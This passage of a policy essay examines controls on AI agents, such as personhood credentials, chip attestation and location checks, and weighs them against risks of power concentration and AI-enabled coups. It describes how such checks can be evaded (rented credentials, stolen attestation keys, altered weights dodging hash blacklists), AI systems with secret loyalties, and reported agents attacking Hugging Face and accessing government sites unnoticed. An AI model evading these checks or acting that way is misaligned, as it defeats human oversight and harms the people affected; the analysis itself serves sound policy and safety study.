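The best-known personhood system is World ID, from a project that Sam Altman co-founded. World gives people a credential after a device called the Orb scans their irises, and regulators in several countries have investigated how it handles this data. According to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026), World launched tools for banks in October 2026 that combine cryptographic credentials with tests for a live person and checks on AI agents. *Denne løsningen skal «bevise» at du er et menneske* (Knudsen, 2026) reports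 that Zoom and several banks are introducing World ID. World has also released free software for proving age or identity on a phone, according to *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* (McConvey, 2026). British Columbia's provincial government offers a more conventional alternative, a digital "Person Credential".

### Tokens that websites already accept

Simpler anonymous tokens are already widely used. With Privacy Pass, a standard from the IETF, the internet's main engineering body, a user receives a batch of tokens and uses one on each visit to a website. The website can check that a token is genuine and unused, but not who received it. According to Mozilla's *pact anonymous credentials for the web* (2026), Apple uses the protocol for its private cloud service, Google's Chrome uses it to hide users' internet addresses, and the search engine Kagi uses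 it for private searches.

These tokens are a limited control on agents because nobody can cancel them individually once a user has them, as Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains. If a platform gives a user 100 tokens and the first is used for an attack, the site can block that request, but the other 99 still work. A newer design puts a hidden counter in a reusable credential. The site can lower the counter after bad behaviour without learning its value or recognising the visitor, and the credential stops working when the counter reaches zero. In the version Cloudflare describes, a site needs the issuer's private key to check a credential, so a credential issued by Cloudflare works only on sites that use Cloudflare.

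The strongest form of anonymity makes some controls impossible. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) is a draft standard that would let websites admit wanted bots and limit how often each one visits without linking a request to its sender. According to an earlier version of the draft (2026), the system can't support block lists or audits of a bot's behaviour. A site can't refuse a bot because of an earlier request if it can't tell that both requests came from the same bot. The baker's tag allows a ban because the company can use it to recognise her every time she returns.

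Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is working with Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others on a design called PACT. A service that already knows a user, such as a paid VPN, would vouch for them without revealing who they are. An AI agent could carry its user's credential, or the company running the agent could vouch for it. The participants began sketching PACT at a workshop in May 2026, and Mozilla says it still needs thorough security analysis.

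### Binding an agent to its owner

A thief who copies an agent's secret key can use it with a different program. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called BAID that is designed to prevent this. An approved institution first checks the agent's owner, who can then prove they passed without giving their name. The agent's identifier includes a hash of its program and another of its settings, so changing either changes the identifier. As the agent works, it produces zero-knowledge proofs that it is running the registered program. Each proof also covers the previous one, so nobody can secretly reorder the steps.

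BAID is a prototype, and its proofs are slow to generate. On an Apple M1 computer, each stage took between 9 and 19 milliseconds to run but between 15 and 40 seconds to prove, about 2,000 times as long. Checking a proof took less than a tenth of a second. Each extra step made the proof about 250 kilobytes larger. At that rate, a task with 1,000 steps would produce a proof of roughly 250 megabytes.

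Even these proofs don't cover the language model that decides what the agent does. The model runs on a company's servers, and BAID proves only that its answers came from there. Proving the model's calculations would be much harder. If the proof took 2,000 times as long as the calculation, a ten-second answer would take more than five hours to prove. The real time would probably be far longer, because data-centre chips do much more work in ten seconds than an M1 does.

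BAID also checks the owner's face before sensitive actions by comparing 128 numbers from a camera with 128 stored ones. The comparison alone doesn't show that the new numbers came from a live face, so a thief with a copy of the stored numbers might simply submit them. BAID protects privacy less than Chaum's design does, because it publishes which agents belong to which user number. Anyone who worked out whose number it was could find all that person's agents.

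### Chips that report what they run

A program can't prove that it is the only copy of itself. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) concludes that copies of an agent can't be reliably told apart unless each is tied to particular hardware. To make this possible, a manufacturer can put a secret key in each chip. When the chip starts, it calculates a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with the key. A customer or regulator can check the signature and compare the hash with a list of approved software. Nvidia's data-centre chips have supported this process, called attestation, since the H100, mainly so that customers can check that a cloud company can't read their data.

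"Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", a proposal from researchers including James Petrie and Nora Ammann, would go further. A second processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip, would check each task against a set of rules and could block it. Governments could agree to update the rules later without replacing the chips. The design could work well for limiting how many chips train a model together, since the processor could count them.

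Recognising a rogue agent would be much harder, because a model performs the same kinds of calculation whether it is answering customers or planning a theft. A chip could refuse to load weights whose hash was on a blacklist, but changing a single number in the weights would change the hash, probably without noticeably affecting the agent.

Requiring attestation from ordinary devices would also give manufacturers a lot of power. Apple has offered device attestation for users since 2022, through Private Access Tokens. Mozilla objects that if these were more widely used, people would need expensive hardware from a few companies to use the web. In 2023, Google abandoned a more restrictive proposal that would have let websites refuse any browser they hadn't approved.

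### Finding a chip by signal delay

A chip can also help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than:

200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The calculation divides by two because the signal travels there and back. The chip is usually much closer than the calculated maximum, since cables don't run in straight lines and equipment along the way adds delay. If part of the route might be a radio link, the safe limit is 1,500 kilometres, because radio signals travel faster than light does in fibre. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away but can't make it seem closer.

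Suppose a chip is meant to be in Singapore, but smugglers have taken it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A signal from a server in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds to reach the chip and return through fibre, so the chip would fail a test that requires a reply within 10 milliseconds. A chip in Jakarta might pass. Servers in several cities would narrow down the location, and a reply within one millisecond would place the chip within 100 kilometres of the server.

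In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that uses signal delay to estimate which country a chip is in. Customers would be able to choose whether to install it. Hendrycks and colleagues treat adding location checks to chips as a well-defined technical problem, but they consider it harder to enforce export controls and to verify that owners have scrapped their old chips.

Like a chip register, these checks could expose smuggling but not an agent that rents a server in a licensed data centre.

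| Technology | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Privacy Pass tokens | In wide use |
| World ID | In use, with banks and Zoom introducing it |
| Anonymous credentials with hidden counters | Draft standards |
| PACT | Early design |
| BAID | Research prototype |
| Attestation by AI chips | Available on data-centre chips |
| Location checks by signal delay | Built by Nvidia, but voluntary |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Proposal |

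Most organisations use far simpler methods for their own agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of 45.6% for organisations that run agents on shared access keys. Sharing keys makes it hard to tell which agent did what.

### Borrowed credentials and invented people

Cryptography can prove that someone has a valid credential but not that its owner is the one using it. An agent could therefore rent a credential, and the rent could be small compared with its other costs. An eight-chip server costs about $11,700 a month at $2 per chip per hour, so paying someone $200 a month for a credential would add less than 2%. The risk to lenders may deter renting more than the price does, since lenders could lose access to cloud services and custodians could reveal the lenders' identities.

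Keeping a credential's secret inside a phone's security chip would make it harder to copy. But someone willing to lend their credential to an AI agent could leave the phone plugged in and approve whatever the agent requested. Issuers could require people to return regularly for another check, which would catch some stolen credentials but not willing lenders.

A dishonest issuer would be a bigger problem. If someone bribed a bank employee to create 10,000 credentials for people who didn't exist, every proof made with those credentials would be mathematically valid. A site that knew which issuer they came from could reject all of that issuer's credentials, but this would also shut out the issuer's honest customers. PACT hides the issuer from the site to protect users' privacy, which makes the fraud harder to trace. Mozilla suggests using encrypted reports to calculate a score for each issuer,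 so that sites could see which issuers were linked to the most abuse without learning who had vouched for whom.

Governments that issue credentials can be dishonest too. A government could give its own agents credentials for people who don't exist, or refuse credentials to its critics. Audits would help only if the auditors could refuse the government's demands.

### Could a government force the custodians to cooperate?

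The 0.9% figure for bribery assumes that the custodians fail independently. If all five were in one country, its parliament could pass a law ordering them to open every identity, and they might not be allowed to tell anyone. Placing them in five countries with different allies would make this harder, but it would also slow legitimate investigations. Governments might also refuse to let foreign organisations decide whether their police could identify a suspect.

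A government might not need the custodians. If the police seized the baker's phone and extracted s, they could calculate her tag for any website and look for it in the site's records. Her internet address or payment card might identify her sooner. Anonymous credentials protect much better against routine tracking of everyone than against a determined investigation of one person.

### Attacks on the hardware and the mathematics

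Secure chips are vulnerable to people who can open the machine. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel and AMD server processors. The researchers could also make an AI system appear to have Nvidia's protections when it didn't. A stolen key could defeat a location check too, because a computer near the trusted server could answer in the missing chip's place.

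An agent renting a server remotely couldn't attach this equipment itself, but a dishonest data centre could. Attestation is therefore more reliable as a check on customers than on the company that owns the chips.

Adler and colleagues' assumption that AI can't break advanced cryptography is also less certain than it was in 2024. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their recent findings in cryptography. They had told the US government about weaknesses that they said posed no immediate threat to the public. No public evidence shows that these weaknesses affect anonymous credentials, but outsiders can't rule it out without knowing what the weaknesses are.

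Some Privacy Pass tokens rely on RSA, a system that is secure only if nobody can factor very large numbers. PostQuantum.com reported in September that Stephen Weis of Anthropic had used Claude to factor an 896-bit number, a new record. Cloudflare's example uses a 2,048-bit number, which would take tens of billions of times as much work to factor by the best published method, though a new method could reduce that work.

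If AI did break the signatures in one of these systems, agents could invent as many people as they liked until issuers replaced the system. Breaking the encryption could expose every customer's identity without the custodians' help, including identities in records that cloud companies had kept for years. Chaum's original design protected privacy better. Its defence against forgery relied on codes that nobody had proved secure, but he could prove mathematically that no amount of computing power would link a person's numbers. The baker's scheme gives up that guarantee so that a court can identify her, which is a good reason for companies to delete the encrypted identities after a year or so.

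### What a valid proof leaves out

All these methods could work perfectly and still admit an agent that later does harm. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a credential showing what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. They list verifying an agent's intent as an unsolved problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could have passed checks on their identity, software and location, because OpenAI was running them.

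## Would these controls replace a rogue-AI risk with a concentration of power?

Even if cryptographers solved every problem with credentials, somebody would still have to decide which agents to refuse, whose identity to reveal and which systems to switch off. A leader who controlled those decisions could use them to stay in office. Critics of central control fear a concentration of power, in which a state, firm or small group gains control that others can no longer check or reverse. This is more serious than ordinary abuse of power, which a court or a later government can correct.

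### How a leader could turn the controls on people

The most direct way to concentrate power with these controls is to deny opponents compute or agents. Suppose an opposition party uses 500 agents to answer voters' questions and plan its campaign. Six weeks before an election, officials cancel the agents' identifiers, citing a security problem. If banks and websites refuse agents without identifiers, the party loses much of its workforce, and a court ruling three months later comes too late. Officials might not need to give an order. Cloud companies that feared fines might drop the party as a risky customer, as banks have dropped honest charities.

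Officials could also find a legal reason to act against almost anyone. Rozenshtein (2025) notes in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that the United States has thousands of criminal statutes and millions of regulations, and that Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would overlook minor breaches. AI could detect nearly all of them, and agents' logs would provide a lot of evidence. Rozenshtein worries mainly about a president enforcing every law against everyone. A government that recorded everyone's breaches but punished only its critics would be harder to challenge, because each punishment could look justified on its own.

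The registry and the logs would also show which journalists, unions and political parties people's agents dealt with. The amount of data once offered some protection. If an official can read the logs of 200 agents a day, checking 100 million agents daily would take 500,000 officials, but AI can now do the reading. In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team in the Trump administration, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them a way to resign. It later used AI to judge whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein points out that the same technology could search every message employees send for signs of disloyalty, and that Meta couldn't have refused, because anyone can download Llama.

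A government might exempt its own systems from these controls. The EU's AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a registration law had the same exemption, a government could trace everyone else's agents while running some that nobody outside it could trace. If investigators then found an unregistered agent in a newspaper's computers, they couldn't tell whether a criminal, a foreign power or their own government had sent it.

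Finally, a leader could use an emergency to suspend appeals and court review. The United States already has more than 40 national emergencies in force, and judges usually defer to presidents who invoke national security. Rozenshtein imagines a foreign AI attack on the power grid, in response to which the president orders AI to monitor all network traffic and screen financial transactions. The crisis passes in 48 hours, but the monitoring stays in place, ready for the next emergency. The president's own AI systems might also decide what counts as a threat.

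Governments already have some of this power. The order against Anthropic in June 2026 needed no new law or agent registry. The question is therefore how much power new controls would add. A compulsory agent registry would probably add a lot, because no government has a comparable record of what people ask others to do for them. Identity checks on people who rent servers would add much less.

### AI-enabled coups

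In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a country. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions. But even those leaders needed soldiers to obey them, and dictators need civil servants and workers afterwards. People can refuse. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could remove that check:

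- Singular loyalty: a leader replaces soldiers or officials with AI systems that openly obey only the leader.
- Secret loyalty: AI systems appear to serve an institution but follow hidden instructions from someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built them. Each generation of AI could pass the loyalty on to the next.
- Exclusive access: a few people have much better AI than everyone else for designing weapons, hacking or planning political strategy.

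Licensing could contribute most to exclusive access. If only two or three developers could get a licence, few other companies would have the expertise to check their systems for hidden loyalties. If there were only a single national project, there might be nobody outside it who could do this. The project could audit itself, but the AI doing the audit might have the same hidden loyalty. A shutdown power could also give a leader exclusive access, if they used it to switch off every advanced system except one.

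Forethought still recommends quite a lot of regulation. Governments would supervise leading developers more closely, developers would disclose what they use their compute for, and autonomous weapons would have an off switch that humans control. Davidson and his co-authors want several institutions to share these powers, and they advise against merging AI development into one project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

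The analysis, which Forethought published in April 2025, concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in the relevant fields. Such AI did not exist at the time, but the analysis said it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years, partly because AI would speed up its own development. There is now some evidence of this speed-up. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, reports a METR finding that progress in Anthropic's models has roughly doubled in speed, mainly because AI does a growing share of the development work.

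A leader wouldn't need such advanced AI to weaken a democracy gradually. Forethought calls this "backsliding" and lists selective prosecution and wider surveillance among the methods. An agent registry would be more useful for backsliding than for a sudden coup, which depends on military force.

### Why past dictatorships ended

The economist Bryan Caplan discusses lasting dictatorship in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a 2008 book that Nick Bostrom co-edited. In extracts that Econlib (2005) published, he notes that the main totalitarian regimes didn't last very long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people resume fairly normal lives after Mao.

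Caplan concludes that a totalitarian regime survives only if it can find successors who still believe in it. Rival countries make this difficult. To keep up with them, a regime has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world, and they may then lose faith in the system. He therefore fears technology that solves the succession problem and movement towards a world government, which would have no rivals.

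AI might help a regime outlast its leader. Forethought suggests that coup leaders could use AI systems to preserve and pursue their goals far into the future. Rozenshtein describes a more modest version, in which a model trained on a president's speeches and orders checks every official memo against the president's likely wishes. Nothing technical would stop officials from using such a model after the president died.

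The fear of world government is less relevant to most of the controls proposed for AI agents. Cloud companies in 50 countries could check their customers' identities while those countries remained rivals. Caplan's warning applies much better to the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom considers in his vulnerable world hypothesis. In another extract, from Econlib (2008), Caplan describes a "particularly scary" future in which exaggerated fears of doomsday become the reason for a world government, which then turns totalitarian.

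Caplan also argues that inaction is underrated. His example is that countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century often became rich, while some that waged "total war" on it starved. This is a fair warning about drastic programmes, but it is weak evidence about a threat that copies itself, which could become harder to remove if a government waited a month, as poverty does not. Caplan didn't want to alarm anyone either, and wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over this possibility.

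### What could happen without public control

If governments leave AI alone, power may gather in a few companies instead. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) expects people to depend increasingly on AI for protection against other AI. Protective AI would find weaknesses in software, detect fraud and eventually defend countries against one another's AI-run armed forces. When she wrote, the top companies' models were still within a few months of one another in capability, so customers had a choice. If AI research accelerated sharply and one company pulled ahead, governments might depend on that company for their defence.

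Public control of the largest AI companies is still weak in the United States. On 29 September 2026, their executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that the document leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority would receive reports or be able to impose penalties.

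Governments look like a larger danger than companies in the most detailed recent forecast, *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026). It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that AI far more capable than humans arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers want. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's home government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

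These are largely gut estimates, as nonplus says, but the reasoning is useful to both sides. If governments keep companies in check, then weakening public oversight should raise the 8%. But one of the two largest routes is an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company. Licensing could encourage that alliance, because the company would need the licence and the leader would want the company's AI. (The other is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, which controls that slowed only the democracies would make more likely.)

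People who want power could also use ownerless agents, or imitate them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state launches a cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power and claims emergency powers. An ownerless agent would be easier to blame than a foreign power because it has no government to deny the accusation. Görgen reports that OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026, and that OpenAI didn't notice. If a company can miss what its own agents are doing, an outsider would find it very hard to disprove a false story about an agent with no owner. Reliable identifiers and logs would make such a story easier to check, so agent registration could make this way of gaining power harder, even though it could create others.

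A rogue-AI disaster might also lead to much harsher controls than anyone is proposing now. Bostrom used this as an argument for preparing in calm times. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of a disaster and that the panic afterwards would raise the chance of entrenched power by 5 percentage points. Waiting then adds 0.5 points on average. If early, limited controls add 0.2 points themselves, they reduce the overall chance of entrenched power only if they bring the chance of a disaster below 6%.

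That calculation assumes that early controls don't make the later ones worse. If officials already had a registry and monitoring equipment, a panic might raise the chance of entrenched power by 8 points instead of 5. The early controls would then have to bring the chance of a disaster below 3.75%. The argument for acting early is therefore stronger for measures of little use to a despot, such as helping hospitals secure their computers, than for a national registry.

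### A comparison with invented numbers

The choice between the two dangers can be written as a sum. Suppose that over the next ten years, a set of controls would cut the chance of a rogue-AI catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points and raise the chance of entrenched power by 0.4 points. These numbers are invented too. Let R be the harm a rogue-AI catastrophe would do and P the harm entrenched power would do. The controls are worth having if:

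0.005 × R > 0.004 × P, which means R > 0.8 × P

They pay only if the catastrophe would be more than 0.8 times as bad as entrenched power. Ordinary costs, such as paperwork and stolen identity documents, would raise the bar further. Small changes in the inputs make a large difference:

| Cut in the chance of catastrophe | Rise in the chance of entrenched power | How bad the catastrophe must be, compared with entrenched power |
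|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.4 points | More than 0.8 times as bad |
| 0.1 points | 0.4 points | More than 4 times as bad |
| 0.5 points | 0.05 points | More than 0.1 times as bad |
| 0.1 points | 0.05 points | More than 0.5 times as bad |

Nobody has good evidence for any of these inputs. No one has confirmed that an ownerless agent exists, so there is no record of how often such agents cause disasters or how many disasters a given control prevents. The evidence on the risk of concentrated power is one 18-day shutdown of two models.

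Expert opinion doesn't narrow the range much. Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. Spread evenly, that is about 0.05 percentage points per decade, so controls that added 0.4 points would add eight times his estimate for a decade. The same 0.4 points is less than a fiftieth of the 23% from nonplus. The two estimates concern different events and rest on different assumptions, but a policymaker looking for a baseline would find little else. Estimates of the rogue-AI risk are just as scattered. Kornbluh reports that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, warned of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to 12 months, while other researchers doubt that the risk is above zero.

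The harm done by entrenched power also depends on how long it lasts. If people have a 10% chance each year of removing a regime, it lasts ten years on average. If AI systems replace the soldiers and officials who might have turned against it, the chance might fall to 1%, and the average would rise to 100 years. Suppose a rogue-AI catastrophe would do as much harm as 50 years under the regime. The controls in the original example would easily be worth having if the regime lasted ten years on average, but not if it lasted 100. They stop being worth having at about 62 years, or a 1.6% chance of removal each year, and no one can predict that chance to within a percentage point.

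A rogue-AI catastrophe could also be permanent, if it killed everyone or if humans never regained control from AI. Irreversibility would then be an argument for the controls as well as against them. Devastation as Bostrom defines it, by contrast, would leave most people alive to rebuild.

Forecasts are likely to contain errors, so controls that a legislature can easily withdraw have an advantage over those it can't. A two-year trial of identity checks, for example, would produce evidence about whether they work. But delaying controls can also be risky, because a developer can't recall an open-weight model once it is released, and people might be unable to remove an established population of AI agents.

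### Resilience as an alternative

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this kind of sum can't guide policy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of similar ones, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules, but AI catastrophes have neither a record nor a precise model, so forecasts are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. They also argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject.

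They prefer resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm from any source, through measures such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, better security for ordinary computers and more technical experts in government. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. Nonproliferation has a single point of failure. If someone leaks a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one, the restrictions fail, and nobody has prepared another defence. Nonproliferation could also leave many businesses dependent on the same few models, with the same weaknesses, much as computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows.

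Resilience can cut off the income of an ownerless agent that lives by crime, an advantage that these essays don't discuss. Suppose the agent earns $1,000 a week from fraud and spends $200 of that on compute. If banks learned to stop 85% of its fraud, it would earn $150 and could no longer pay for its server. The banks wouldn't need to know who owned the agent or which country it was running in, and nobody would need to register.

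In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan list three features that make a government measure "extraordinary" and therefore harder to justify. It acts on harms that officials expect but haven't seen, it restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of government. The June order against Anthropic had all three. A law requiring identity checks on cloud customers would at least go through the normal process.

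They warn that such measures tend to escalate. If the gap between the best private models and those anyone can use is only a few months, restricting the best models gains only that much time. A government that wanted more would have to restrict open-weight models, then research, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They also give a counterexample from the 1990s, when the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and policy changes later reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

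The essay is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI is changing the job market slowly but thinks its risks are different, because dangerous abilities can appear in a model without its developers expecting them, and attackers can use them without waiting for workplaces to reorganise. He thinks this can justify stopping companies from releasing products. His objection is serious because resilience takes years to build and a new ability can arrive in one release.

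Events have also weakened part of Narayanan and Kapoor's original 2025 essay. They expected organisations to discover badly behaved systems in less important settings before trusting them with anything consequential. OpenAI's agents did misbehave in a test, but the test damaged another company. They also expected automated searches for software flaws to keep favouring defenders. In their later essay, they accept that AI might upset the balance between attack and defence for a while, and that schools, hospitals and small government agencies are at real risk.

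Resilience can concentrate power too. If Cotra is right that only AI can defend people against AI, the company or government with the best defensive AI will have a great deal of influence. To counter this, Narayanan and Kapoor propose making powerful AI widely available, including through open-weight models. They admit that this would make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever appeared. It would also give ownerless agents better models.

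Some people accept the policy without the theory behind it. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects the idea that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies, but finds that the policy conclusions "may be correct". Its reason is that it would be too dangerous for a country facing such a powerful technology to slow down its own defences. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, have also moved a little towards their critics. They call advanced AI transformative and want a "broad portfolio of defenses", in which resilience is central but not the only defence.

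Most resilience measures are worth having whichever side is right, since they also help against human criminals and give a leader little new power. But they can't replace every control, because better security at a hospital doesn't stop an agent from attacking somewhere else, and somebody still has to be able to close the agent's accounts. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves doubt that the US government is good at this kind of patient work. They warn that neglecting resilience may force it into restrictions that are more burdensome and less effective.

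### Safeguards for the controls

If a legislature does create these powers, it can make them harder to abuse. No single safeguard covers all five of the methods a leader might use:

| Safeguard | What it mainly blocks | How a government might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates | Using an emergency to suspend review | Renewing the power automatically or attaching it to a bill that has to pass |
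| Warrants | Reading registry and log data, including to find offences by critics | Asking a secret court for one warrant that covers millions of people |
| Split custody | Denying compute or agents to opponents, and revealing identities | Appointing allies to every body that has to agree |
| Public reporting | Hidden patterns in who loses access | Classifying the figures |
| Independent audit | Secret loyalties and false claims about what a system does | Dismissing the auditors or refusing them access |
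| The same rules for government agents | Exempting the state's own systems | Using a contractor's agents instead |

Emergency declarations and ordinary laws need different expiry dates. Rozenshtein suggests that emergency declarations should lapse after 30 or 60 days unless Congress renews them. A law on registration or customer checks might last three years, which is long enough to learn whether it works. Judging by the record of American surveillance law, an expiry date helps most when legislators know how officials have used the power. The law should also require officials to delete the data when the power ends, or the registry could outlast the power it was built for.

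A warrant should cover one agent or one principal, and a judge should have to approve it before officials learn a name or read a log. This needn't slow down the response to an attack, because a cloud company can stop the agent before officials get a warrant.

Custodians who share a decryption key already divide the power to reveal identities. A law could divide the power to refuse service in the same way. It could let one official suspend a customer for 72 hours, after which the suspension would end unless an independent body agreed to it. For political parties and news organisations, the law could require a court's agreement before any suspension. This exception would also give a rogue agent that had taken over a newspaper's account more time to spread. If the agent's copies double every three days and a judge takes three days to decide, there will be twice as many copies by the time of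 the decision.

Public reports should give the number of suspensions, refusals and identity requests, how many were reversed on appeal, and how many rogue agents officials found. They should also show who was affected. If groups that criticise the government held 10% of registered accounts but received 40% of suspensions, the difference would need an explanation. Percentages based on only a few cases can mislead, since two suspensions out of five is also 40%.

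Auditors need to be independent of the officials who use the powers. Kornbluh notes that the US government's AI testing centre is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. Rozenshtein proposes a separate inspector general for AI, with technical staff and clearance to examine classified systems, but warns that the agencies it inspects might capture the office. To look for secret loyalties, auditors would need access to a model's internal workings and training data. Forethought also proposes sharing important findings with legislators from every major party, so that a president's allies couldn't withhold them.

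Government AI agents should have identifiers, logs and an off switch like everyone else's. A sealed part of the register, open to a court, would allow the secrecy that undercover police work may require. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent suppliers and make sure that no single person can command enough of it to stage a coup. Large operations could require approval from several senior officers, with a court able to veto unlawful orders.

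A determined leader with enough support could remove most of these protections. Forethought still expects them to reduce the danger, because many people who would seize an easy opportunity wouldn't spend years creating one. Some protections are also harder to remove because they involve other parties. For example, a government can't change its contract with an AI supplier by itself. Warrants and public reports would do little in countries without independent courts or a free press, and a government there could copy the registry without the safeguards. That is a reason to prefer designs that collect less data, such as a registry that covers businesses and public bodies but not people's personal agents.

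When a US president wants a new power, Congress can attach conditions to it. Limiting the power later is harder, because the president can veto the bill and Congress can rarely find the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. The AI Kill Switch Act, which sets no expiry date for shutdown orders, would give Congress an opportunity to attach conditions.
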